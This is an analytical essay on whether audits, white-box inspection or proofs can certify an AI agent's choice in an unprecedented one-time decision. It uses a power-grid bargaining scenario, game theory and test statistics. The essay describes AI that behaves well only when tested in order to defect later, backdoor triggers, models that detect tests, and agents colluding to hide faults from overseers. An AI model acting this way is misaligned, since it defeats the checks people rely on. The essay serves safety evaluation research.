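# Whether inspecting an AI system can certify its choice in an unprecedented, high-stakes, one-time decision

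## The one-time decision and the kinds of inspection

People inspect AI systems to learn how the systems will behave before relying on them. An inspector can run a system on test cases, examine the numbers inside it, or try to prove mathematically that it cannot misbehave. Each method works best when the system later faces situations like the ones the inspector studied, so the hard case is a decision unlike any that came before.

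Suppose a storm worse than any on record knocks out half the power stations in a region where two companies run neighboring grids. The eastern company has given an AI agent sole control of its battery reserve. The agent offers the western company's chief engineer a deal in which the battery will carry her grid through tomorrow if she sends her spare power east tonight. She has to go first, and she cannot get the power back once she sends it. Tomorrow the agent can either discharge the battery as agreed or keep the charge for its own side, which game theorists call defecting. That choice, in its exact circumstances, is the decision point, and the engineer would like to know tonight what the agent will choose.

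Her decision is difficult because it is unprecedented, high-stakes and made only once. The agent has managed the battery through heat waves and equipment faults but never through a collapse like this one, so no past test resembles tomorrow. Novelty alone would be manageable, since an engineer who wonders how a new pump controller copes with salt water can try it and see. Here nobody can run a trial, because that would mean blacking out a region to watch what the agent does. High stakes alone would be manageable too. Airliners land with hundreds of people aboard, but they land every day, so there is a long record to judge them by. Because this decision comes only once, the agent also has no future dealings to protect, whereas a coal supplier delivers this month partly because it wants next month's order. If the agent defects, nobody can correct it and run the night again.

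### What it means to certify a choice

Certifying the agent's choice means giving a justified upper bound on the probability that it defects at the decision point, and stating the assumptions behind that bound. For example, an inspector might certify that the probability is at most 2 percent, provided that nobody updates the agent overnight and the grid stays within the voltage range the engineers tested. How low the bound must be before she should send the power depends on what she stands to gain and lose. The probability describes what an inspector is entitled to believe, even if the agent's design already settles what it will do.

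An agent with a good average record can still be almost certain to fail in a particular case. If an agent has kept 9,990 of its last 10,000 agreements, it might lapse at random about once in a thousand times. The record fits equally well with an agent that breaks its word whenever the other side cannot retaliate, if that happened only ten times. The second agent will almost certainly defect tomorrow if the other side cannot retaliate then.

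In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes conditions under which good average behavior is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. Developers can then tolerate distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which they trained or tested a system and those it meets later. The system does badly for a while, then adapts once they retrain it on the new cases.

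Christiano also gives a formula for this. Let ρ be the largest loss any single decision can cause, k the delay (counted in decisions) before retraining takes effect, and T the number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, to order ρk√T. If ρ and k are both 1, the total over 10,000 decisions is on the order of 100, or 0.01 per decision. For one decision it is on the order of 1, which is the largest loss that decision can cause. The western engineer could therefore lose her whole grid under the same guarantee that makes a long series safe. Even for long series, the mathematics is rigorous only for a simple class of learning problems, and Christiano argues heuristically that neural networks will do about as well.

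The closest established equivalent to a certificate is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, uses the standard definition of a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for "a given application in a given operating environment." Like a certificate, a safety case names its conditions, but it covers a longer period because engineers maintain it from early development until they retire the system. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), traditional safety cases also rely on well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, which modern AI systems lack. In the grid crisis, nobody has a list of the ways battery agents fail, because no battery agent has been through a regional collapse.

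### Behavioral audits, white-box inspection and proofs

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network turns its input, such as text or sensor readings, into a list of numbers and passes the list through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output. The multipliers in that arithmetic are called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same in ordinary use. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with the input.

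A behavioral audit looks only at how a system responds to an inspector's inputs. The engineers could put the agent through a thousand simulated emergencies and count the broken promises. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this kind of access as the minimum any auditor should have, because auditors can try situations that have not yet come up in use and can keep the same tests when developers change the model's architecture. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behavior in practice, which is too strong for a decision point, because the guarantee at best covers the inputs that somebody tried. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors choose by rule of thumb and miss unusual failures such as backdoors, which are hidden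 triggers for behavior that ordinary tests never bring out. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behavior to match.

White-box inspection reads or alters a network's weights or activations. Casper and colleagues argue that it lets auditors find rare failures more reliably, study the mechanisms behind bad behavior, and bring out dormant abilities through fine-tuning (further training). The weights are especially appealing for a one-time decision because they determine how the network will respond to any input, including future ones. But they are hard to read, so in practice inspectors mostly look for telling patterns on inputs they already have, then argue that the same patterns will operate at the decision point.

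Who may inspect the system is a separate problem. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the model's owner as the typical investigator with white-box access. A company that deploys somebody else's model usually gets the logs and prompts but not the weights, which the paper classes as grey-box access, and an outside regulator gets only inputs and outputs. The western engineer is also an outsider. Like her, the party that must commit first will often have the least access, unless the other side opens the system to inspection.

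A proof establishes that a system has a stated property on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Engineers might prove that, for any frequency reading between two limits, the battery controller never exceeds its rated output. Because the proof covers every input in the set rather than a sample, it rules out even rare violations of the property there. But it can certify the one-time decision only if the set contains the decision point and the property captures what keeping the agreement means. That property is much harder to write down than a limit on output.

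Audits and white-box inspection both gather evidence on familiar inputs, the situations that inspectors can present to the system. That evidence applies to an unprecedented, one-time decision only if it still holds under distribution shift.

### Generalization without room for mistakes

Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes." Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, has a larger disaster in mind than a blackout. He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real chance of going rogue successfully, in the worst case by taking power from humanity altogether, and safe if it gives the AI no such option. Developers can train and test an AI on safe inputs as much as they like, but they must then rely on it not to go rogue on dangerous ones. They cannot check this beforehand, because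 the check would itself expose them to the disaster.

Carlsmith uses "input" to mean the AI's whole situation, including its history and the actions open to it, and not just the text it receives, so the difference between safe and dangerous inputs need not be visible. He gives the example of a laboratory that can effectively supervise only some of its AI's tasks. The unsupervised tasks are the dangerous ones, but they may look exactly like the others.

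He lists five difficulties that make the leap worse. Inspectors may misjudge behavior even on safe inputs if the AI takes many complicated actions in a field they do not understand. Developers may also recognize bad behavior but fail to train it away. For example, they still cannot make models immune to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), although the models are capable of behaving well and the lapses are easy to spot. Some harmless inputs are impossible to produce, so no test can show how an AI would act in a world where someone really has cured cancer. Tasks that last many months yield too few examples to train on. The supply of safe inputs also shrinks as systems improve, since an AI that is good enough at hacking or manipulation is dangerous in settings that used to be harmless.

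The other two difficulties bear most directly on inspection. The first is that an AI may work against the tests. Engineers normally reason that if a system trained on situations A also behaved well in B, it will probably behave well in C. Carlsmith observes that this inference weakens badly if the AI knows which situations its developers can test and is behaving well in order to reach C. Nuclear engineers have hard problems too, but a nuclear plant is not trying to be unsafe, as he remarked in a September 2025 talk. The second difficulty is opacity. Carlsmith calls people's ability to predict what a network will do on new inputs by examining its weights "quite limited," and a superhuman system might reason with concepts that people cannot follow at all.

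Carlsmith still does not think the leap is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him if he could, though Bob has never had the chance. Engineers got the moon landing right on the first try that mattered. An AI also has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every one that people can imagine.

These reasons are not equally strong. Carlsmith conceded in the talk that Bob also wants to stay out of prison. An office worker who could embezzle is held back by security checks, the law, and what other people would think, as well as by honesty. When a choice is made only once and the agent can't be held to account afterward, most of those restraints are gone, and the inspector can rely only on what they know of the agent's character. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about learning that much, because researchers can test an AI in vastly more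 situations than anyone has ever tested a human, and at computer speed. He thinks it may not be hard to trust an AI of roughly human ability at least as far as people trust each other. He also says that this standard is not enough, since nobody should be comfortable giving a human the option of taking over the world either.

The point about the inputs the system actually meets is the most useful one for the western engineer. She needs a certificate only for tomorrow, so she can ignore every other crisis if she can describe tomorrow well enough to say what the certificate covers.

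Carlsmith's most detailed case for optimism is a thought experiment in which developers can never test their AI with fans of the Miami Dolphins. The AI always has access to a button that gives it more computing power, which would help with almost any task, and the developers want it to leave the button alone. They can train it with other people, hold back fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, and then check whether the restraint carries over to each of those groups on the first try. If it does, and the AI is not misleading them, they have little reason to fear that it will press the button with Dolphins fans. The argument works because switching to Dolphins fans is like changes the developers have already studied, but going from no real chance at power to having one may not be. Carlsmith accepts this, and suspects that some "stepping into the unknown" will remain however good the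 science becomes.

### More than one leap

In an earlier essay, *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith examined the claim that people must get AI right on the "first critical try." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, uses the phrase for the first time people operate an AI intelligent enough that a misaligned one would kill everybody. Carlsmith defines a critical try more broadly, as any action that would end in critical failure if a given assumption were false. Drinking from a newly bought bottle of water is a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water isn't poisoned. The drinker could not learn from being wrong, but a single chance is frightening only when the outcome is in real doubt, and the water is almost certainly safe.

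Carlsmith explains the moon landing in the same way. People get complicated things right the first time by practicing in lower-stakes settings that are close enough to the real one. The serious worry about AI is that no practice setting will be close enough, and he treats that as a separate claim that needs its own argument.

The word "first" matters too, because others may follow. If an AI becomes able to take over the world and declines, its makers may then build a more powerful one, which has to decline as well. Danger can also come from several AIs that could take over only by coordinating, or from many that grab power separately over a short or long period. People may not know when such a moment has come. Carlsmith grants in the 2025 essay that getting the first leap right is meaningful evidence about the method, but he adds that a misaligned AI may pass up a chance because it expects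 a better one later. He recommends that developers raise an AI's abilities only while its inputs are still safe, and test the finished system thoroughly before it meets a dangerous input, so that it doesn't gain new abilities and face a new temptation at the same time.

In a series of leaps, each certificate also has to give a smaller bound than for a single leap. If the probability of defection is at most 1 percent in each of ten decisions, the probability of at least one defection is at most 10 percent, because in the worst case the probabilities add up. A developer who plans to make the leap with every new generation of system needs a much smaller bound each time than the western engineer, who needs the battery once.

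## How accurate inspection must be before cooperation pays

The western engineer can calculate how small a bound she needs once she assigns values to the possible outcomes. Game theorists usually model such choices as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward). If both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff), where T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, because T > R and P > S. So two self-interested players each get P, although both would prefer R.

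The engineer's case is simpler because she commits first. If she keeps her spare power, there is no deal and both sides get P. If she sends it and the agent discharges the battery, both get R. If she sends it and the agent keeps the charge, she gets S and the eastern company gets T. The agent will know what she did when it chooses, so she only has to estimate how it will respond.

### The threshold for trust

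Let x be the probability that the agent cooperates. Sending the power is then worth xR + (1 − x)S to her on average, and keeping it is worth P. Sending it is at least as good as keeping it if x is at least (P − S)/(R − S).

Suppose R is 3 and P is 1. If S is 0, the threshold is 1/3, so she should send the power even if she thinks the agent will probably keep the charge. If S is −1000, because a betrayal would black out her whole grid in the storm, the threshold is 1001/1003, or about 0.998. T isn't in the formula because her loss doesn't depend on how much the other side gains, though T may affect x by changing how tempted the agent is.

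The same condition is easier to use as odds. She gains R − P, which is 2, if the AI cooperates, and loses P − S, which is 1001, if it betrays her. The odds of cooperation must be at least the ratio of the loss to the gain, here about 500 to 1. A certificate with a bound of 2 percent guarantees odds of only 49 to 1, so it is good enough when the loss is at most 49 times the gain. If the other payoffs stay the same, S can be no lower than −97.

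Averaging payoffs makes sense even for a decision made only once, because game theorists choose the payoffs to match the gambles a person would accept. If an engineer dreads a blackout out of proportion to its cost in money, S is lower and the threshold is higher.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose she puts the probability of cooperation at 0.9 before any inspection. An inspector then examines the agent and reports a pass or a fail. The inspection passes 95 percent of agents that would cooperate (its true pass rate) and 5 percent of agents that would defect (its false pass rate).

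By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a pass raises her probability that the agent would cooperate from 0.9 to about 0.994. Out of 1,000 agents like this one, 900 would cooperate, and 855 of them pass. The other 100 would defect, and 5 of them pass. So 855 of the 860 agents that pass would cooperate.

That probability is below the 0.998 she needs to justify sending the power. Sending it after a pass is worth about −2.8 to her on average, compared with 1 for keeping it. A pass justifies sending only if the false pass rate falls to about 1.7 percent, so that fewer than two of the hundred defectors pass. Passing more of the cooperative agents hardly helps, because even if all of them passed, the false pass rate could be no higher than 1.8 percent.

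The required accuracy also depends heavily on what she believed before the inspection. The table gives the largest false pass rate she can accept, again with R = 3, P = 1 and a true pass rate of 95 percent.

| Probability of cooperation before inspection | S = −10 | S = −100 | S = −1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| 0.9 | no inspection needed | 17% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | no inspection needed | no inspection needed | 19% |

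The inspection with a 5 percent false pass rate is easily good enough if she starts at 0.99, but too weak by a factor of more than 25 if she starts at 0.5. Yet her starting figure is the number with the least evidence behind it, because nobody has observed a large number of battery agents in a regional collapse. She may also count the same evidence twice. If her 0.9 already rests on the agreements the agent has kept, she learns much less from an audit of similar agreements than its pass rates suggest.

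A second inspection can make up the difference if it catches defectors that the first one missed. If it also passes 95 percent of cooperative agents, it needs to fail only about two thirds of the defectors that passed the first inspection. If each inspection is wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the second would fail about 95 percent of those defectors. It would add nothing if the same trick could fool both, so an inspector has to show whether the errors are independent.

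### The false pass rate at the decision point

This arithmetic uses the false pass rate at the decision point, which is the chance that an agent that would defect tomorrow passes inspection tonight. An inspector can't measure that rate directly, but he can measure, on familiar inputs, how often the inspection passes known defectors, such as agents that researchers trained to defect.

Suppose half of the agents that would defect tomorrow also cheat in small ways during ordinary operation, and the inspection passes only 5 percent of them. The other half defect only when nobody can retaliate, so they look exactly like cooperative agents during the inspection, and 95 percent of them pass. Overall, 50 percent of the agents that would defect tomorrow pass, and a pass raises the engineer's probability of cooperation only from 0.9 to about 0.945. Sending the power after a pass then has an expected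 value of about −52.

The inspector's 5 percent figure is correct for the agents he measured, but the certificate fails because future defectors include a kind missing from his sample. Even if the inspection caught every ordinary defector, a pass would no longer be enough to justify cooperation once this hidden kind made up about 1.8 percent of all the agents that would defect.

### Agents that expect others to see their plans

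So far the agent's choice has been treated as fixed, but an agent that expects an inspection might choose differently because of it. Suppose T is 5, and the engineer sends the power only after a pass. An agent that plans to cooperate gets 3 if it passes and 1 if it fails, which averages 2.9 if it passes 95 percent of the time. An agent that plans to defect gets 5 if it passes and 1 if it fails, which averages 1.2 if the false pass rate is 5 percent. Defecting is the better plan only if the false pass rate is above 47.5 percent. An inspection can therefore be far too weak to satisfy the engineer and still make cooperation the agent's best plan.

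Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, work out this kind of reasoning for two firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a penalty p. Each firm first discusses its decision with its board, and word may leak. Suppose a firm believes that its plan to sue would leak to the other firm with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue too. Suing gains the firm r but adds an expected loss of pε, so the firm does better to cooperate if pε > r. If the penalty is a hundred times the reward, a leak probability just above 1 percent is enough.

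Halpern and Pass call such players translucent. Standard game theory treats players as opaque, meaning that a player who considers switching strategy assumes everyone else's choices would stay the same. A translucent player compares her present plan with what she believes would happen if she switched, including how the others would react. Halpern and Pass show which strategies remain possible if everyone is rational in this sense, believes that the others would be rational even if she switched, and so on without end. These are the strategies that survive repeated removal of "minimax dominated" ones. A strategy is minimax dominated if the worst payoff from some alternative is higher than the best payoff from that strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst payoff from defecting is P and the best payoff from cooperating is R, which is higher, so cooperation survives. Defection survives too,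 so translucency makes cooperation reasonable but doesn't guarantee it.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) gives a condition under which a player does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting. Cooperating costs him c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. He believes that the other will cooperate with probability β, and that if he switched to defecting, the other would notice with probability α and defect too. Cooperating earns him βb − c on average. Defecting saves the cost but lowers the chance that the other cooperates to (1 − α)β, so he earns (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when αβb ≥ c. If the benefit is four times the cost and β is 0.8, α has to be at least about 0.31. If α is zero, no benefit is large enough, as with opaque players.

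The α in this condition is the player's own belief, and it may be wrong. To explain why people cooperate in anonymous laboratory games, Capraro and Halpern suggest that participants carry over an expectation of being detected from everyday life, where other people often do notice. A later version of the paper cites experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. An AI agent could make the same mistake and cooperate more than the inspection justified. An agent that correctly worked out what inspectors cannot see would have an α close to zero for the high-stakes choice.

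The philosopher David Gauthier had already argued from translucency in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He thought that people can judge one another's disposition to cooperate imperfectly but better than by guessing. A "straightforward maximizer," in his terms, does whatever pays best at each moment, and defects when he can get away with it. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people he takes to be like himself and protects himself against the rest. Gauthier asked when it pays to be constrained. The answer depends on how often constrained maximizers recognize each other, divided by how often straightforward ones fool them. If m is the share of constrained maximizers in the population, that ratio must exceed

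(T − P)/(R − P) + ((1 − m)/m) × (P − S)/(R − P).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = −1000 and m = 0.9, the sum is 2 plus about 55.6. The 2 measures temptation and matches the battery agent's condition, since a true pass rate of 95 percent is twice a false pass rate of 47.5 percent. The 55.6 measures the danger of being exploited, so when betrayal is catastrophic, nearly all the required accuracy is needed to protect the trusting party. This term matches the engineer's requirement, since 95 percent is about 55.6 times 1.7 percent.

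In the one-time case, deterrence is also weaker because inspection ends before the agent acts. Inspection tonight gives the agent a reason to plan to cooperate, but once the power has arrived, the agent can choose between 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If it is free to reconsider, it could sincerely plan to cooperate, pass, and then change its mind. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, and other philosophers, including Derek Parfit, rejected that step. The engineer does not need to settle that dispute, but she does need to know whether the disposition that passed will still control the agent's choice tomorrow. Halpern and Pass note a similar difficulty in modeling leaks directly, because it is unclear what "intending" an action means for players who can revise their plans.

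### Programs that read each other

A program can remove that difficulty, because code that nobody edits will follow the same rules tomorrow as tonight. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before it acts. His program, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies therefore cooperate. If either player switches to a different program, CliqueBot defects against it, so neither player gains by switching, and mutual cooperation is stable even in a game played once.

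CliqueBot defects even against a cooperative program that differs from it by a single character. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation," instead searches for a mathematical proof, up to some fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit it, so its false pass rate is zero.

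When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, the reasoning looks circular, since each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the copies do cooperate if the limit on proof length is large enough. Their argument uses Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. If there were a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. So, by the theorem, such a proof exists, and the copies find it.

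Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, work out what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot loses because it cooperates by default, even though both programs have the same ability to search for proofs. An engineer who sends the power because the inspector found nothing wrong is in CupodBot's position.

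Nobody can yet read a large neural network the way these programs read each other, so Duclaux and colleagues also model partial transparency. Instead of the other's code, each program receives a belief, which gives a probability for each program the other might be. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with reaches its caution level, which plays the same role as the engineer's 0.998. DupocBot loses its protection in this setting because a misleading signal can give high probability to a cooperative program when the real opponent is something else.

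Duclaux and colleagues prove that this kind of transparency achieves nothing if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side and takes any action the player likes. The stable outcomes are then exactly those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. In their example of testing, one side sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, so the program can do anything on other inputs without detection. Tests can then discourage defection only if the program cannot tell the real situation from a test. The battery agent can defect undetected if it can tell the engineers' simulated emergencies from tomorrow's situation.

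When the signals do carry information about behavior, the simulations show a sharp threshold for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs and payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They worked out the stable outcomes for each level, and also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. At a caution level of 0.8, every stable outcome at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative outcome appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

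Cooperation required more transparency as caution increased. At a caution level of 0.5, cooperation appeared at a transparency of 0.14 when signals reflected how programs behave, and at 0.07 when they reflected how similar the code looks. At a caution level of 1, it appeared only when each program knew exactly which program it faced. The engineer's 0.998 lies between 0.9 and 1, the two highest levels that Duclaux and colleagues tried, so the model suggests that she needs close to full transparency. This is only a rough indication, because the model has eight short programs, all known to every player, whereas she cannot list all the ways a neural network might behave. Some of the results also assume an answer to an unsolved question about the length of proofs. If that assumption is wrong, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but no longer through a single threshold.

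Duclaux and colleagues present their finding as a warning. Many safety schemes use AI agents to check or report on each other, and agents that cooperate in that setting cover for each other against the people who rely on them. Transparency that helps the engineer trust the battery agent could therefore do harm between two agents. If both companies handed the exchange to AI agents, being able to verify each other's intentions might help the agents keep the bargain, but it might equally help them agree to hide a fault.

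### How well people predict strangers

Psychologists have measured how well people judge whom to trust in one-time decisions. In the best-known experiment, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) put 99 strangers into groups of three and let them talk for 30 minutes. The participants knew that a Prisoner's Dilemma was coming and could make promises that nobody would enforce. Each then played once with each of the other two, for $3, $2, $1 or $0, and predicted what the other two would do. The researchers kept each player's choices secret from the others. The 198 predictions were right more often than chance.

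In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined that experiment with five later ones, two by other researchers and three of their own. Across about 700 participants and nearly 1,400 predictions, the combined odds ratio was 2.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. The odds that people predicted cooperation were therefore about twice as high when the other player was going to cooperate. Results varied widely, and one of the six studies found no accuracy at all. The analysis left out participants who announced that they would defect, since everybody believed them. The figure therefore describes how well people detect defectors who keep quiet or lie, which is harder and more relevant.

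An odds ratio of 2.19 is far too low for the engineer. At that ratio, if people judging strangers passed 95 percent of those who would cooperate, they would also pass about 90 percent of those who would defect. A pass would raise her probability only from 0.9 to about 0.905. Cutting the false pass rate to 1.7 percent while still passing 95 percent of cooperators would require an odds ratio of around 1,100. Longer acquaintance might help, but the evidence is thin. In one of the six studies, the few participants who already knew each other predicted perfectly, but in another, acquaintances did no better than chance.

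The conditions of the conversation may also matter. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students talked in groups of three for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. They correctly guessed how their partners had played toward them 109 times out of 206, and chance would have given about 108. Unlike the people in Frank's experiment, these students could not ask each other about the decision they would face. Their conversations were also shorter, so not knowing about the game may not fully explain the different result.

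Manson and colleagues found two further problems that an inspector of AI systems might also face. An earlier study had linked four gestures (crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the face and touching the hands) to less generous play, but in the new conversations, people who made these gestures more often were no more likely to defect. The students also seem to have expected their partners to act as they had, since about 87 percent of their guesses matched what they had just done to the same partner. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the students were more likely to expect cooperation from partners who scored higher for psychopathic traits such as manipulativeness, perhaps because such people can be charming.

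The stakes in these experiments were a few dollars. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied larger ones using the British television show *Golden Balls*. At the end of each episode, two contestants who have already played several rounds together secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot, which averaged over $20,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. This game is gentler than the engineer's because P and S are both zero, so a contestant who expects the other to steal loses no money by splitting.

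Contestants responded to how others had treated them earlier in the show. Van den Assem and colleagues had expected contestants to be more likely to split with opponents who seemed likely to split, but they were not. Perhaps contestants could not tell who would cooperate, or they could tell and it made no difference to their choice. The study recorded their choices but not their predictions, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

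*Split or Steal?* also reports that contestants cooperated surprisingly often over sums that would matter to most people in ordinary life but looked tiny beside the show's other jackpots, an effect it calls "big peanuts." The same sum can evidently lead to different behavior depending on what people compare it with. An inspector might therefore match the stakes of a trial run to those of the real decision and still get the wrong answer, if the agent compared the two with different things.

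## What a clean behavioral record implies about an untested choice

If the eastern company allows it, the western engineer can learn far more about the battery agent than a game-show contestant knows about an opponent, because her inspectors can run the agent through thousands of simulated emergencies before she decides. If the agent keeps every agreement in them, that limits how often it could break its word in similar emergencies. Whether the limit applies tomorrow depends on how closely tomorrow resembles the simulations.

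### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose the agent would defect in a share p of such emergencies, and the tests are independent of each other. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would have made a clean record less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the largest p that survives:

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean tests therefore bound the rate at about 3 percent. When a betrayal was worth −1000 to the engineer, she could accept a defection probability of at most 0.2 percent, so she needs about 1,500 clean tests. If the agent fails once, she needs about 2,400 tests in total for the same bound.

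*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that an auditor needs ln(1/η)/ε tests to have a probability of at least 1 − η of seeing a behavior that occurs in a share ε of tests. Going from 95 to 99 percent confidence raises the engineer's 1,500 tests only to about 2,300.

An agent with a failure rate above the 95 percent confidence bound would rarely produce so clean a record. This does not mean the agent has a 95 percent probability of being safe. Turning the record into a probability requires a starting belief about the failure rate. Someone who starts out thinking every failure rate is equally likely should put the chance of failure on the next test at 1/(n + 2) after n clean tests, or about 0.07 percent after 1,500. Someone who starts out more suspicious should put it higher.

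Safety engineers described the limits of this method in 1993. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours, the usual standard for critical systems in airliners. By the rule above, showing this would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Butler and Finelli argued that combining several separately written programs, each moderately reliable, would not solve the problem, because nobody could show that their failures were independent enough. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by reasoning about how testing should change a person's beliefs. After a failure-free run of some length, a person who started with no strong opinion should give only about even odds to another run as long. Someone who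 is confident of a billion failure-free hours after seeing a few thousand must have been nearly as confident before testing.

The engineer needs only 0.2 percent, and she can easily run 1,500 tests because software agents can take them in parallel at computer speed. But all 1,500 could test something other than the choice she needs to certify.

### When the real case is unlike the tests

The bound assumes that the real case comes from the same distribution as the tests, meaning the same possible situations with the same probabilities. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on roads where snow is rare, then sold to someone in a region where it snows constantly.

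More tests do not help rule out an agent that defects only when nobody can retaliate, unless some simulation convincingly removes the threat of retaliation. Suppose the engineer gives a 5 percent probability to that kind of agent, 5 percent to one that lapses at random once in a hundred times, and 90 percent to one that always cooperates. After 1,500 clean tests she can all but rule out random lapses, but the probability of the first kind of agent rises slightly, to about 5.3 percent, and would stay there after a million more.

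Srivastava, in a preprint, proves a limit that holds however an auditor analyzes the results. Suppose a trigger for bad behavior appears in one test in 10,000 but always appears in real use. An audit of 1,000 random tests then has about a 90 percent chance of never including it. If one system is safe and another behaves identically except that the trigger always causes the worst outcome, any estimate of the real risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, will be off by at least 0.23 on average for at least one of them.

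A limited change in conditions does less damage, and an auditor can calculate how much. Let a(x) be the probability that the audit presents situation x, r(x) the probability that real use presents it, and f(x) the probability that the agent defects in it. The audited failure rate is the sum of a(x)f(x) over all situations. The real rate is the sum of r(x)f(x), which equals the sum of

a(x) × [r(x)/a(x)] × f(x).

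Let r(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and a(x) its probability in the audit. If W is the largest value of r(x)/a(x), the real failure rate is at most W times the audited rate. For example, if 10 percent of the simulated emergencies happen at night but half of the real ones do, and nothing else differs, W is 5. An audited bound of 0.2 percent then becomes 1 percent, and the auditor needs five times as many clean tests to bring it back to 0.2 percent. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses the same ratio to estimate the probability of rare events, a method called importance sampling.

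For one specific decision, r(x) is 1 for tomorrow's exact situation and 0 for every other, so W is one divided by the probability that the audit would have presented exactly that situation. If that probability is a, the bound after n clean tests is about 3/(na), where na is the number of times the auditor should expect to have tested tomorrow's exact situation. Unless na is above 3, the bound is at least 100 percent and excludes nothing. To bring the bound down to 0.2 percent, na must be about 1,500. If the audit could never have presented tomorrow's situation, W is infinite. No derivation from the same information can improve on W, because an agent that defects only in tomorrow's situation has a real defection rate exactly W times its audited one.

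### Choosing a class for the decision

The usual way around this is to treat the decision as a member of a class. Nobody has tested tomorrow's decision, but inspectors may have tested the agent on hundreds of "requests to betray a partner," and tomorrow it will have an opportunity of that kind. If the class is the right one, its failure rate applies to tomorrow's decision.

Every decision belongs to many classes, and what a clean record implies about it can vary greatly with the class used. Suppose the inspectors ran 3,000 simulated emergencies, all clean, and then sorted them by how closely they resemble tomorrow's.

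| Class of simulated emergency | Clean tests | Upper bound on defection |
|---|---|---|
| All emergencies | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| The agent has made a promise | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| It has made a promise, and the partner has already delivered | 40 | 7% |
| The partner has also lost any means of retaliating | 4 | 53% |
| All of this happens during a regional collapse | 0 | none |

The record is spotless in every row, but the engineer should send the power if she uses one of the first two rows and keep it otherwise. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined statistics showing that living in Madeira harms most Englishmen but helps most people with tuberculosis, and asked what to advise an Englishman with tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Under that rule, the engineer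 would use somewhere around the third row, but only because the inspectors happened to run 40 tests of that kind.

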